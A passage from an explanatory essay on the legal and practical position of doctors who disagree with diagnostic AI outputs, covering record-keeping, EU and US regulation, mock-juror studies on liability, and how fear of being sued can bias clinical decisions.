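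On this account, opacity is a reason to test a worrying output, not to ignore it. The dermatologist can follow that advice by taking a biopsy of the mole. The advice is less helpful to Dr Parker, whose patient needs a decision before anyone can gather much more evidence.

The doctor may also have to tell the patient about a system's weaknesses. Since the Montgomery case of 2015, British doctors have had to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz thinks this could include a higher risk of misdiagnosis if the system is known to perform poorly for the patient's group. If the system has only not been tested on that group, disclosure might not be required.

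### What to write down

The AI's opacity helps the doctor when a court asks whether she had a duty to follow the output, but it may hurt her when the court examines the evidence. In Keefe (2010), an employer had failed to take legally required measurements of workplace noise, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. In Shawe-Lincoln (2012), the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Berz concludes that judges may hold missing AI records against a doctor or hospital that should have kept them, though she doesn't think this reverses the burden of proof, which normally stays with the patient. She recommends recording both the output and the doctor's interpretation of it.

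A useful note on the mole would include the probability the dermatologist estimated before she saw the report, the report, and the software version. It would also include her reason for disagreeing, such as an old photograph showing no change, and what she and the patient agreed to do next. The version matters because an update may change the software's answer before the case reaches court. Writing the note at the time protects her from inventing better reasons after she learns the outcome.

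If the doctor writes "AI output opaque, disregarded" in her notes, she has documented her choice but not justified it, because recording a bad reason does not improve it.

Berz considers settling the remaining disputes by letting the algorithm decide, asking a second doctor, or involving the patient, and finds drawbacks in each. She thinks the choice should depend on the context, and that high-stakes cases might go automatically to another doctor, particularly if the system reports low confidence or high risk. Low confidence seems the wrong trigger for referring a disagreement, because a dermatologist has less reason to doubt herself when the classifier that contradicts her reports low confidence than when it reports high confidence.

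Berz also suggests standing panels of experts in medicine, data science, law and ethics. These would be too slow for most individual diagnoses, but a panel could review a clinic's past cases in which its doctors disagreed with the system, and tell them in which kinds of cases the system tends to be right.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act protects a doctor's ability to reject an output but does not specify when she should. Article 14(4)(d), whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output". Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

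These requirements concern how companies design and supply their systems. A dermatologist who overrides a correct report can't cite Article 14 as proof that she acted reasonably. National negligence law still determines whether she did.

The requirements also do not apply to medical devices yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, with no new obligations, unless they significantly change its design. If a classifier's makers keep retraining it, whether the new obligations apply may depend on which updates count as significant.

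The amendments may also change what the Act requires of medical AI. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, the Commission should be able to limit some requirements where the law on a type of product already gives equivalent protection. Medical devices have their own European regulation, so some of the Act's requirements might eventually not apply to them separately.

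American law refers more directly to whether a doctor can check a system's reasons, but it does so to decide which software to regulate as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, it lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she needn't rely primarily on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mole classifier can't qualify, however clear its explanations are. A language model that diagnoses from written cases might qualify, but its written reasons may not be the real basis for its diagnosis.

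Software that fails this test is still legal, but its makers have to comply with the rules for medical devices. So the test doesn't bar a doctor from relying on an opaque system or determine whether she should reject a particular output.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

In an American malpractice trial, a lay jury often decides whether the doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues used more than 1,300 members of the public as mock jurors. The jurors read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality.

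| What jurors heard about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with its rate of missed findings | about a third |
| The AI found it | nearly three-quarters |

The jurors may have been fair to the radiologist who disagreed with the AI. She had received a warning that the others hadn't, so she had more reason to look again. If she dismissed it without checking, she arguably deserved more blame.

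A jury sees only the disagreements that ended badly. In the German breast-screening study, most of the alerts that radiologists rejected were probably false alarms, and those women had no missed cancer to sue over. Jurors also judge with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's mark on the scan shows jurors clearly where the abnormality is.

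Telling jurors about the AI's error rates seems to help a radiologist who contradicted it. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right, and are more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't. The most relevant figure in such a trial would be how often the AI is wrong when it reports a bleed that a radiologist doesn't see, but hospitals rarely know it.

Whether a doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors and another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 75 per cent of jurors found fault. When the radiologist read it both before and after, 53 per cent did. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from answering before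 consulting the AI, so the procedure that looks better in court may not be more accurate.

### Judgements about treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German laypeople and added German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

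Participants thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. But a doctor who rejected the advice also gave a different dose, so these comparisons mix the effect of the dose with the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Grouping the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two.

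| Who gave the rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the same dose 0.42 points lower if the AI had disagreed, whether the dose was standard or not. German physicians showed a clear difference only for the nonstandard dose, and German laypeople only for the standard one. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants didn't generally think it unreasonable to disagree with the AI. The case involved a choice of dose, and they might judge a disagreement about a diagnosis differently.

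### When fear of blame changes the decision

A doctor who expects to be judged this way may choose the option that is safest for herself over the one her evidence supports. Suppose the dermatologist gives a mole a 0.08 probability of being melanoma, and the classifier flags it with a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability rises to about 0.21, which is still below the biopsy threshold of 0.25, so she should leave the mole and perhaps check it again later.

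If she also counts the harm a lawsuit would do to her, she might treat a missed melanoma after a warning as equal to five unnecessary biopsies instead of three. Her threshold then falls to 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17, and she removes the mole. The evidence and the patient's interests haven't changed, but he gets a scar because she is afraid of being sued.

One unnecessary scar is a small harm, but the same pressure could affect more dangerous decisions. If Dr Parker withholds blood thinners against PE-TER's advice and her patient dies of a clot, the program's recommendation will be strong evidence against her. If she gives the full dose and the patient bleeds to death, she can say she followed the hospital's system. She may therefore be tempted to give a drug she thinks is more likely to harm the patient than to help.

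An all-clear can have the opposite effect. A doctor who is worried about a scan may feel safer taking no further action once the AI has called it normal, since jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who shared the AI's mistake than on one who worked without AI. In a pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of lung cancers on chest X-rays without AI, but between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. The study didn't test whether liability was the cause, but anything that rewards agreement with the AI could make such errors more common.

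In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Neither the survey nor the mock trials show how often doctors change a decision because of this concern.

Pressure to agree with the system could sometimes improve care. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to adopt CORA's correct answers far more often than they gave up correct answers of their own, so such pressure might have raised their scores. But fear of blame pushes a doctor to agree just as hard when she knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, which is when her disagreement is most valuable.

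An agreed procedure like the one suggested for Dr Parker's hospital could reduce the pressure, because a court could judge a doctor by whether she had followed it. Berz wants the institutions that approve and endorse AI systems to carry more of the burden of justifying their use. She also suggests that lawmakers consider no-fault compensation where opacity makes it impractical to work out who was responsible. Under such a scheme, a patient with a missed melanoma could receive money without proving negligence, and the dermatologist would have less to gain from agreeing with a report she had good reason to reject.
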